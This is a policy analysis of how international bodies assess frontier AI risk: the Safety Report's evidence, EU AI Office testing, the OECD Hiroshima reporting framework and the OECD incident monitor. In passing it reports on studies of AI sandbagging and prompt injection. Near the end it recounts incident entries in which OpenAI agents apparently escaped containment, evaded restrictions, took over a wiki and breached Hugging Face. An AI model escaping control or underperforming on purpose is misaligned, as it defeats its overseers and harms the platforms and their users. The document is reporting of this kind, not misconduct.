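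Counting the asterisks understates the companies' contribution. Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, a study of models that deliberately underperform, but its entry has no asterisk. Nor does the entry for Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. The rule does not cover the Frontier Model Forum, because it is an association of AI companies rather than a company. The Apollo study of o3 has no asterisk either, although OpenAI staff helped write it.

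A simple count also gives a philosophical article the same weight as a set of test results. Many of the academic papers on loss of control discuss whether human extinction is plausible, or what might cause a model to pursue the wrong goal. Companies matter more as sources on what the newest models can do. For example, the Safety Report includes a chart that compares leading models with human experts on tasks relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and all the chart's data come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

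Readers of the full text can see the asterisks, but the executive summary has no references, so an official who reads only the summary cannot tell which findings came from a developer.

The government entries show how differently Britain and the EU contribute. In the section on cyberattacks there are four each from American, British and EU bodies. Three of the British entries are AISI's, and they include results from its tests of advanced models. The EU's four are these:

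- a review of cyber threats by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency
- a report on foreign manipulation of information by the EU's diplomatic service
- a European Defence Agency paper on trustworthy military AI
- a Commission publication on research with both civilian and military uses

These are reports on threats and policy, not tests of models, but they still have some influence. ENISA's review is one of two sources for the judgement that AI has mostly sped up or enlarged existing kinds of attack rather than created new ones. An agency can reach that conclusion by studying attacks, without access to an unreleased model.

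All four government entries on loss of control are British, and one of them is the 2025 edition of the Safety Report. AISI's researchers also wrote several of the papers in the last row. No EU institution published any of the entries on loss of control or on biological and chemical risks. Of the 21 entries from think tanks, non-profits and industry associations, none comes from an organisation headquartered in the EU, though three come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London.

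Researchers at EU universities and institutes are better represented among the report's sources. A team that included researchers from CISPA, a German security institute, wrote the cited paper on indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI system in a web page or document. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of the Technical University of Vienna studied how well language models can probe computer networks for weaknesses. Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart tested whether language models can deceive. Their work shows that EU researchers can produce useful measurements without special access if the public can already use the model.

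Some of the evidence also comes from the report's own writers. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute in London is an author of four entries on cyberattacks, two of which are versions of the same preprint. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research co-wrote the paper from which the loss-of-control section takes its account of risky deployments. The factors in that account are how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Research institutes can therefore contribute to the Safety Report both through their publications and through the people Bengio appoints. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it does not make the research wrong.

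### What the writers add to the test results

A test result often means little until somebody compares it with others. Anthropic found that Claude placed in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Bengio and colleagues compare the two results to show that success in one contest is a poor guide to real attacks. They also compare Anthropic's uplift study with the earlier ones that had found little effect, and explain that the earlier studies were small, the participants may not have been representative, and models had improved since.

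The Safety Report also states how strongly the evidence supports a claim. In one table, it assesses whether AI contributed to trends reported by security firms and governments. It judges that AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. It judges that AI's contribution to the rise in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. A firm that sells protection against AI-assisted attacks has little commercial reason to publish the judgement about data theft.

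Disagreements are more useful to a government when it knows what they are about. Some experts think that AI makes biological weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does. Others stress that a beginner would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. These views are partly compatible, because a model could explain a procedure well without enabling a beginner to perform it. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Testers can investigate capabilities and behavior, at least in existing models.

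Each section also lists gaps in the evidence. The Safety Report notes, for instance, that researchers have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, and that most cyber tests measure isolated skills rather than a whole attack. A government with a small laboratory could use such a list to choose work that others have neglected. AISI or a developer could draw up a similar list, but might find it harder to persuade other governments that it had no stake in the result.

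### What only another test can settle

Synthesis works much less well when a developer has made a mistake or left something out. The writers can compare a company's claim with published research, and reviewers can object if the writers misdescribe the claim. But if the underlying data are private, nobody on the team can repeat the measurement. Developers sometimes report dangerous-capability tests in little detail or withhold the results because they are sensitive.

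Outside testers have already found abilities that pre-release testing seemed to miss. Bengio and colleagues note reports that third parties added software tools to some models and got better hacking performance than earlier tests had shown. One of their sources is XBOW, a security company that announced its tools had doubled GPT-5's performance. XBOW sells AI hacking tools, so it had an interest in an impressive result. Still, the example shows a limit of literature reviews, since Bengio and colleagues could report the discrepancy only because someone else had run the models again.

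Another example is the November 2025 Key Update's chart of how often attackers succeed at prompt injection, in which they use special inputs to get around a model's safeguards. The chart compares models from several companies and suggests that the success rate has fallen, although attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. The figures come from an Anthropic document, which took them from a study marked with an asterisk as industry research. The chart gives policymakers a convenient comparison, but Bengio's team did not independently check the numbers.

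Biological safeguards pose a harder problem. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic said their tests had neither proved the model dangerous nor ruled out that it was, while at Google DeepMind a test had set off an early warning. All three may have been right to be cautious, but an outside reader of their documents cannot tell whether there was a real danger that the tests were too weak to detect, or no danger at all. To find out, a government would need its own experts to examine the models, including, for some questions, versions without safeguards.

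### How far the evidence lags behind the models

Bengio and colleagues considered research published before December 2025, and the edition came out in early February 2026. Two months is quick for a report with so many reviewers, but the age of the tests adds to the delay.

The 2026 edition's chart of AISI's work on self-replication shows Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, although the same section cites documents on their successors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, almost 21 months before the edition. AISI needed time to design and publish the test, and there was then a wait until the next Safety Report. More frequent editions would shorten only that wait.

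The finding on half-hour coding tasks was badly out of date by December 2026, and it would have misled even a reader who allowed for further progress. The Safety Report noted that the figure had been less than ten minutes a year before. If task length doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year, so half an hour would become about an hour and forty minutes, but the best models of December "often" completed tasks of a day or more. Part of the gap comes from wording, because the Safety Report described what agents could do "reliably", which is a stricter standard than "often".

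Some findings stay relevant for longer. The warnings that a company's own tests may miss a dangerous ability, and that models may behave differently when tested, apply even to models nobody has built yet. But the edition cannot include a judgement on a particular model that appeared after the cut-off, such as Claude Mythos. A regulator that has to decide within weeks whether such a model is safe needs its own test results or access to someone else's.

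### What the EU contributes to testing

The EU helped write principles for testing before it ran its own tests. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that work on testing, met for the first time in San Francisco. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) describes a Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems that the AI Office coordinated with Britain for the members to endorse. According to the statement, a robust assessment should cover risks comprehensively, yield insights that people can act on, be transparent and reproducible, involve a range of stakeholders, and continue as the technology changes.

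This was a modest success in getting others to adopt European terms. Four months later, Thurnherr and colleagues reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models and that the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations. The AI Office had still helped to lead the drafting, which suggests that a body without test results can shape a text about method. But its partner had many test results, and the principles are so general that few members would have had reason to object. Reproducibility is the most demanding of the six principles, because an outsider needs access to the same model to reproduce a developer's result.

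By July 2025 the AI Office was running tests as part of the network's third joint exercise, which covered AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). One strand examined leaks of sensitive information and fraud. The other examined cybersecurity, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran its evaluations. The network had held earlier exercises in San Francisco and Paris, and all three were meant to improve testing methods as well as obtain results. Small changes in a test's design can greatly alter the score, so two governments that test the same agent may get different results unless they first agree on how to test it.

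The exercise is the clearest evidence that the EU has some testing capacity of its own. How much is hard to tell, because the Commission's announcement gives no scores, does not name the agents, and does not mention access to unreleased models. Taking part in a shared exercise shows that the AI Office has staff who can run an evaluation, but not that they could examine a new frontier model quickly and without help.

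Cooperation with Britain could make up for only part of this. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the AI Office and AISI evaluate models together after release, share tools, and recognise each other's results. But they thought the two bodies should work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or special access to a model. Governments often cannot replace those evaluations with published research. A company may also be less willing to give AISI private information if the results could reach a regulator.

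In February 2026 the EU made a contribution that depends less on access. Nine researchers from the AI Office and two from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a paper in *Science* on how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises their answer, which adapts the principle of proportionality in EU law. An official who wants to justify a particular evaluation would go through these steps:

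1. Suitability: check that the evaluation provides enough information about a specific risk.
2. Necessity: look for other evaluations that provide comparable information, and ask whether any of them is less intrusive or needs fewer resources.
3. Balancing: weigh the value of the information against the burden of obtaining it.

Suppose a regulator is considering two tests of hacking ability, one of which requires deep access to the model. If the other is about as informative and works through the public version, the regulator should choose it. If only the test with deep access can detect the danger, the extra burden may be justified. The researchers therefore want evaluation developers to document how effective and how burdensome their evaluations are, so that others can compare them.

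The paper is about tests and does not report on the safety of any model. Its authors wrote in a personal capacity, so it does not commit the AI Office. But the paper deals with a problem that the EU has more reason than most to solve, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If developers and other regulators adopted these criteria, the EU would have influenced model testing even where it did not run the tests. The method still depends on measurement, because somebody has to run both a cheap test and an expensive one to find out whether the cheap one is as informative.

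The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission chooses up to 60 members for their scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. The panel can prompt official action by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the law's systemic-risk category.

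An alert must give reasons, but it does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. In response, the Commission can use its legal powers to demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. The Safety Report has no similar way to obtain information. If a company declines to explain a result, the report can only record that the evidence is missing.

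This arrangement could connect assessment to testing more closely than the Safety Report does. But developers would be complying with a legal requirement, so their compliance would not be a sign of epistemic authority. The experts also need grounds for suspicion before they can send an alert, and at that stage they may have little evidence beyond published tests and incident reports. The panel's special meeting in October 2026, for instance, came after models had already escaped control.

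## The Hiroshima reporting framework run by the OECD

Much of the newest evidence in the Safety Report comes from documents that AI companies publish in formats they choose themselves. The Hiroshima framework is meant to get companies to answer the same questions in one place. The OECD publishes their answers in full, and its staff later summarise them. Only these summaries resemble a scientific assessment, and they depend on what the companies chose to write.

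### From the Hiroshima summit to the Paris launch

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, G7 digital ministers adopted a package of texts that included a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the code as voluntary guidance on 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. The study is a joint project of Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group.

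The G7 still had no way of knowing who followed the code, and Italy made monitoring a priority when it held the G7 presidency in 2024. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, ministers promised to monitor how organisations applied the code, then called on the OECD to work out how, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American policy group CAIDP. Ministers reviewed the results in October, and the OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit.

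Japan began the Hiroshima process and still promotes it, though the framework can look European because the OECD is based in Paris and Italy commissioned the questionnaire. The OECD's members also include the United States and Japan. In February 2026, Japan's communications ministry co-hosted a session on the framework in New Delhi with the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Companies also contributed to the design, which the OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page describes as "informed by leading AI developers". The EU takes part in the G7, and France, Germany and Italy are members, so Europeans helped to approve every step, but that does not show that they shaped the result more than anyone else.

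Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to report by the launch. Seven were Japanese, six were American and none were European.

### The questionnaire and its rules

The original version, set out in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

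| Section | Questions |
|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 |
| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 |
| Labelling and tracing AI-generated content | 2 |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 |
| Benefits to people and the world | 4 |

Nearly all the questions take a written answer of any length. A company can describe one model, its practices as a whole, or both. Many questions begin with some version of "Does your organization", which a company can answer truthfully without giving much detail. Several combine separate matters, such as one that covers risk metrics, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who disclose them.

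To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD's AI work), or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Fifty-seven countries and one region support the process through a diplomatic "Friends Group", but Bogen and colleagues count 13 members whose organisations cannot report, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. They also list Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, though they note that organisations there might be eligible because the EU itself adheres to the recommendation.

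According to the FAQ of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat confirms that each submitting organisation is in an eligible place, has answered every question, and has provided working links. The secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

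The OECD may ask an organisation for non-public supporting information, and it may delist one that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. But if nobody at the OECD checks the substance of reports, someone else, such as a journalist or an outside tester, has to discover any mismatch. The OECD also warns readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

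### Who reported in the first round

The OECD had published 19 reports by the beginning of May 2025, and 24 organisations had reported by late November. Nine of these organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Most of the leading American developers reported in the framework's first year, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta did not report, nor did any Chinese company.

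Only four reports came from the EU, none of them from a frontier developer. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists Milestone, a large Danish company; KYP.ai, a medium-sized German one; and two firms with fewer than ten employees, MGOIT of Romania and the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI. The OECD defines an advanced AI system broadly enough that a preparatory school in South Korea also took part.

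### One question, three answers

In the first section of the questionnaire, the OECD asks how an organisation tests whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. This question is the closest the questionnaire comes to pre-release testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and KYP.ai each answered it in April 2025 in a document entitled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*.

In several paragraphs, OpenAI described red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to provoke harmful or unexpected behaviour. Before launching GPT-4o, it had worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and saw versions of the model at different stages of training. OpenAI also wrote that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo. For results, it directed readers to its system card for o1, a type of document that developers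 publish alongside a new model.

Anthropic answered in one sentence that directs readers to a section of its online Transparency Hub. It answered most of the other questions the same way. Its report is 10 pages long, compared with 27 for KYP.ai's.

KYP.ai described penetration testing, in which testers attack software to find security holes. It tests each new cloud server, and each new version of its product before customers receive it. Its staff also use a copy of the product. These are sensible precautions for a business software company, but they test ordinary software security, and the answer does not cover what an AI model might do.

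All three answers could be accurate, but an official comparing them would learn little about which company tests best, because they differ in subject and detail and none contains a test result. Anthropic's answer has the further drawback that it changes whenever the company edits its website. KYP.ai's answer probably contains the most information that is hard to find elsewhere, but its product is of least interest to anyone worried about frontier risks.

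OpenAI's answer contains one sign of European standing. Two of the four outside testers OpenAI names, Apollo and the British institute now called AISI, are in London. The company names them for testing models, and it does not mention the AI Office there.

### What researchers learned from the first round

Three groups studied the first round. OECD staff analysed 20 reports for *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, mostly Japanese companies but also four American ones, and then held a meeting with other interested parties. Bogen and colleagues reviewed all 24 reports, conducted interviews, and received 110 responses to a survey of the wider AI community.

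| Study | Evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 20 published reports | Relies on unverified answers from organisations that chose to report |
| University of Tokyo | 11 interviews and a meeting | Covers participants only, and offers little on European firms |
| Bogen and colleagues | 24 reports, 110 survey responses, interviews | Recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so they may not be typical |

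Bogen and colleagues disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all companies they studied, give Brookings general funding, and that one co-author had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Their conclusions about large companies are still fairly critical.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* offers the fullest description of practice. Developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Large technology firms paid more attention than others to risks to society as a whole. Most organisations said they told users when AI was involved, but only some larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar ways to trace AI-generated content. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, whereas those that sell to other businesses often gave the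 information in contracts. Governments can learn from these findings what companies say they do, but not how well any of it works.

Companies took part for different reasons. Some treated a report as a diplomatic signal that they accepted international norms. Others were preparing for regulation or wanted something to show their clients. Several found an unexpected internal benefit, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what.

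Bogen and colleagues focused more on whether outsiders could use the reports. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about models. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and about a third relied heavily on links. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and companies that described red-teaming rarely gave error rates or scores. Some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms, despite having more staff to write the answers.

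About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in any detail. Awareness among officials and businesses in general is probably lower, since Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework's design, fewer than half submitted a report.

Survey participants were also asked whether completing the report had encouraged changes to their internal policies. Their answers would be useful evidence of changed conduct, but Bogen and colleagues do not say how many answered yes.

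The Tokyo researchers proposed a system for scoring reports, but participants objected that scores could punish companies for being honest and discourage others from taking part. This worry is reasonable in a voluntary scheme. But companies also have an interest in avoiding comparison, as Bogen and colleagues point out, because it could expose weaknesses. If nobody compares the reports, a company with good practices gains little from describing them carefully.

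### Version 2.0 and the French presidency

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under the French presidency, after testing the revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) lists the main changes. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use other companies' systems) so that each can focus on the relevant questions. It also covers AI agents and is simpler for small firms to complete. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, which makes it possible to count the organisations that report a given practice.

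More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. Many were French, including Capgemini, Sopra Steria and RATP, the Paris public transport operator. The most important for frontier AI was Mistral AI. Anthropic was not on the list. It is less clear whether Google pledged, because the alphabetical list has a blank where its name would fall.

Pledges did not reliably predict who would report. By 30 November 2026, about 20 of the organisations on the list had submitted a report under version 2.0. Mistral had not, while Anthropic had reported although it was not among the pledges. OpenAI and Microsoft had also reported. One American entry on the OECD's list of submissions is unnamed, but it is probably Google's, since Google's 2025 entry is also unnamed.

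The number of EU organisations rose sharply, as the table shows. The first column covers reports up to late November 2025, and the second covers version 2.0 reports published by 30 November 2026.

| Location of organisation | First round | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 4 | 13 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
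| Total | 24 | 35 |

Ten of the 13 EU organisations are French. The other three are Data Privacy and AI, MGOIT and the advertising technology company Criteo, which the OECD lists under Luxembourg. No Italian, British or Swiss organisation has reported in either round, although Italy's presidency commissioned the framework. The largest group in the first round came from Japan, which had started the process, and the largest in the second came from France, which held the G7 presidency. Encouragement from the sponsoring government may explain much of the participation.

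Some early participants have stopped reporting, at least for now. Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025, the last being Infosys in late December. By 30 November 2026, nine of them had gone more than a year without a new report, including Amazon, SoftBank and two of the four EU firms, Milestone and KYP.ai. The OECD's rules call for a report at least every 12 months and allow it to delist organisations that miss this deadline, but the nine organisations' old reports were still on its website.

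The OECD's next full analysis is also late. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 but now plans to include any that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to its staff article *Inside AI risk management* of 23 November. Until the analysis appears, governments have short articles in which OECD staff give early findings from 31 reports and state that the views are their own.

One of these articles, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, published on 1 December, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model. Six reported no specific way of identifying risks from their agents, even though they had volunteered to describe their practices. The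 tick-boxes are useful here because a reader could not easily have got that last figure from the companies' own websites.

Despite France's interest in the framework, the texts that G7 leaders issued at their 2026 summit in Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process. The omission does not mean the leaders had abandoned the process, since they leave plenty of technical work to their ministers. But they had endorsed the code in 2023, and Évian was an obvious occasion to ask more companies to report.

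### Shared norms and the needs of regulators

Supporters hope that reporting will gradually change what companies regard as normal. A company that has to describe its practices may notice gaps in them, and other companies can read its answers and copy what seems useful. If enough companies begin to use the same terms, standards bodies and lawmakers can build on what is already common practice. A post on the OECD's website describes the framework as "a quiet but significant revolution", though the post gives its writers' views and not necessarily the OECD's.

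Participants themselves described better coordination, which is reasonable evidence for the first step. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. The first reports varied too much to compare easily, and many people in the field knew little about them. Version 2.0 makes it easier to see which practices are common, but showing whether they spread will take several rounds of reporting. Even then, OECD staff would need to separate the framework's effect from that of new laws and customer demands.

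EU law already seems to have affected what companies write in their reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of firms outside the EU to follow its rules so they can sell there. If that is the explanation, the reports are evidence of the EU's market power, which the framework only made easier to see.

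The framework overlaps considerably with EU rules. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions refer to matters covered by EU requirements, and that 58% of those questions, or about 46% of the total, align strongly or partially with the requirements. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, who describe the results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, argue that companies can reuse evidence they prepared for EU compliance, which would save European companies some work. The overlap does not show that the OECD borrowed from the EU, because the G7 adopted the Hiroshima code before the AI Office organised the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

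The reports are of limited use to the AI Office, which has legal powers to demand information that developers would never publish. A Hiroshima report contains only what a company is willing to make public, and the OECD tells companies to leave out confidential material. The largest developers also tend to repeat or link to documents that officials can already read. An official who wanted to know whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack would need the company's test results, and ideally an independent test, rather than a description of the company's testing procedures.

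The reports may be more useful to governments that have neither such a law nor a testing body. An official in one of these countries could use the questionnaire as a checklist when buying an AI system and ask a supplier why its answers are less detailed than a competitor's. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a meaningful report in a company's favour in procurement. They also recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. That would address the main weakness without requiring the OECD to test anything, though someone else would have to do the checking.

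### Standing for Japan, the OECD and Europe

The strongest evidence of the framework's authority is that others use its terms. Companies in several countries have organised public reports around the code's 11 actions, and the leading American developers reported again in the second round. Japan deserves much of the credit because it began the process, and companies now report through the OECD. Europe's share of the credit is harder to identify. Italy and France moved the project forward during their presidencies, but there is no clear case of a term or finding that started in an EU institution and spread to others through the framework.

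Running the questionnaire also gives the OECD some say over the agenda. By adding questions on agents, its staff prompted companies to address a subject they might otherwise have left out. A European government can influence such revisions during its one-year G7 presidency. The silence at Évian suggests that this influence did not extend far beyond the ministers and officials already involved.

The framework has brought little privileged access. The OECD can request non-public information but has not announced doing so, and its published analyses rely on reports that anyone can read. The framework gives neither the OECD nor the EU a right to examine models. By contrast, AISI appears in OpenAI's answers because the institute already had access as a tester.

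Some companies say that reporting led them to clarify responsibilities, which is a real but modest change in conduct. No developer is known to have delayed a model or added a safeguard because of its report. Most of the additional European participants use or sell AI applications. Mistral, the EU company whose conduct would matter most for frontier risk, had not yet submitted the report it promised.

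## OECD definitions, incident records and scenarios

Companies decide whether to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire, but much of the OECD's other work on AI risk does not need their cooperation. OECD staff and expert groups write definitions that lawmakers can copy, collect news reports of harm, rate the abilities of AI systems, and describe how far AI might advance by 2030. They do this without testing frontier models themselves.

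### The definition of an AI system

The OECD first defined an AI system in 2019. In that version, a system pursued objectives that people had defined and produced predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission borrowed heavily from it when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but added a list of the techniques that counted as AI. In November 2023, as the OECD (2024) records in an explanatory memorandum, its member countries approved a new version. EU negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act a month later. The final law has no list of techniques and follows the OECD's new wording closely:

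| Part of the definition | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "Machine-based system" | Same |
| Objectives | "Explicit or implicit" | Same |
| What it does | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Same |
| Autonomy | Differs from system to system | The system is designed to have some level of it |
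| Adaptiveness after deployment | Differs from system to system | The system may have it |

The OECD put autonomy and adaptiveness in a second sentence, whereas the AI Act includes them in the main definition. The Act's wording on autonomy comes from the OECD's 2019 text.

The borrowing went both ways. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed "content" among the outputs, which the OECD's 2019 definition did not do but its 2023 definition does. The European Parliament adopted the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in June 2023, five months before the OECD approved it, but the two institutions were drafting at the same time and either could have thought of it first. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the OECD expected the AI Act to incorporate its revision. More than half of the OECD's members are EU states, so many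 of the same governments were negotiating both texts.

According to an OECD post reprinted by The Living Library, governments wanted a single definition of AI so that their rules could work together across borders. Lawmakers outside the EU have also copied the OECD definition. California's SB 53 uses much of the same wording to define an AI model, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI uses it to define an AI system.

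The OECD definition has influenced what the laws cover more than how anyone assesses risk. It can apply to a spam filter as well as to a frontier model. The AI Act identifies the most dangerous models through its own category of systemic risk, which is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

### How events enter the incident monitor

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The harms covered are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

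The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor applies these definitions to the news. According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), it finds events in reputable media outlets, which it identifies by Alexa rank, a web-traffic measure that Amazon discontinued in 2022. Each entry has an AI-generated summary and a short explanation of why the event counts. The monitor also records the country, the industry, the type and severity of harm, who suffered it, and links to the articles.

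This method favours events that popular news outlets find interesting. An accident at a famous company will probably be recorded, but one at a small firm, or in a country with few large news sites, may not be. An event that nobody tells a journalist about cannot be recorded.

The totals are therefore hard to interpret. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, Cormann told the Delhi summit that incidents and hazards in the media had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Harm from AI may have grown that quickly, but journalists also wrote far more about AI in 2025. At 324 a month, the monitor recorded fewer than 4,000 events that year, across all companies and kinds of harm. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands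 of security incidents. Many of these might not meet the OECD's definition, but the public had heard of very few.

The 2025 reporting framework could fill some of the gaps, because people who know about an event could report it themselves. Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including a product recall portal. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 others that covered important details. Seven of the resulting 29 questions are compulsory: the title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

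Naming the AI system and the organisation behind it is optional. This helps victims who do not know which model harmed them, but it also means a report can be complete without identifying the model. A country that adopts the framework can make more questions compulsory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that researchers generally support incident reporting but have proposed conflicting designs, so a common format would be useful even if each country added to it.

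### An example from September 2026

In September 2026 the monitor added an entry on DseWiki, a German programming site. According to the summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), thousands of OpenAI agents escaped containment, took over the site, and posted more than 18,000 messages there to evade restrictions and share ways of attacking software. According to the same summary, the EU is investigating and OpenAI has acknowledged failures of transparency.

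The monitor labels the event an incident on the grounds that the agents' "malfunction and misuse" directly led to harm. A malfunction suggests a fault in the agents or in the system meant to contain them, while misuse suggests that somebody used them wrongly. A regulator would respond differently to each, and the summary does not make clear which it was.

An official who reads the entry learns which company was involved, roughly what happened and how large the event was. The table below shows what the official would still need to find out.

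| Question | Answer in the OECD summary | Where a fuller answer would come from |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents post? | Messages about exploits and evading restrictions | The wiki's edit history |
| Which model ran them? | No model named | OpenAI's usage records |
| What had people told them to do? | No answer | The agents' instructions |
| How did they get out? | They "escaped containment" | Logs from the testing environment and network |
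| Would they do it again? | No answer | New tests of the same model |

Researchers could answer the first question from outside. For most of the others they would need OpenAI's help.

*Incident 1668* in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection with human-reviewed entries, covers the same event more cautiously. It describes the agents as "apparently linked" to OpenAI and attributes the account to researchers. OpenAI's acknowledgement suggests that the link is real, but someone reading only the OECD's summary would not know that any of the story had been uncertain.

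The monitor has also spread one event across many entries. In July, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 6 August the monitor had at least seven entries connected with this breach. The first, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), reported that nobody had stolen customer data. Two more appeared on 28 July. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) described a single agent that broke into Hugging Face and one customer's account at another company, while the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) described two models that breached Hugging Face and four other platforms and extracted data. Three days later, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing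 Security Breaches* (2026) added that no agents had left OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with breaches at other companies.

Some of these differences probably arose because new facts came out. But a reader who finds only one entry gets a partial account, and anyone who counts entries will count the same breach several times.

### The capability indicators

In June 2025 the OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with people in nine areas, from language and problem solving to robotics. Each area has five levels, from problems that AI researchers have already solved (level 1) to full human ability (level 5). According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them.

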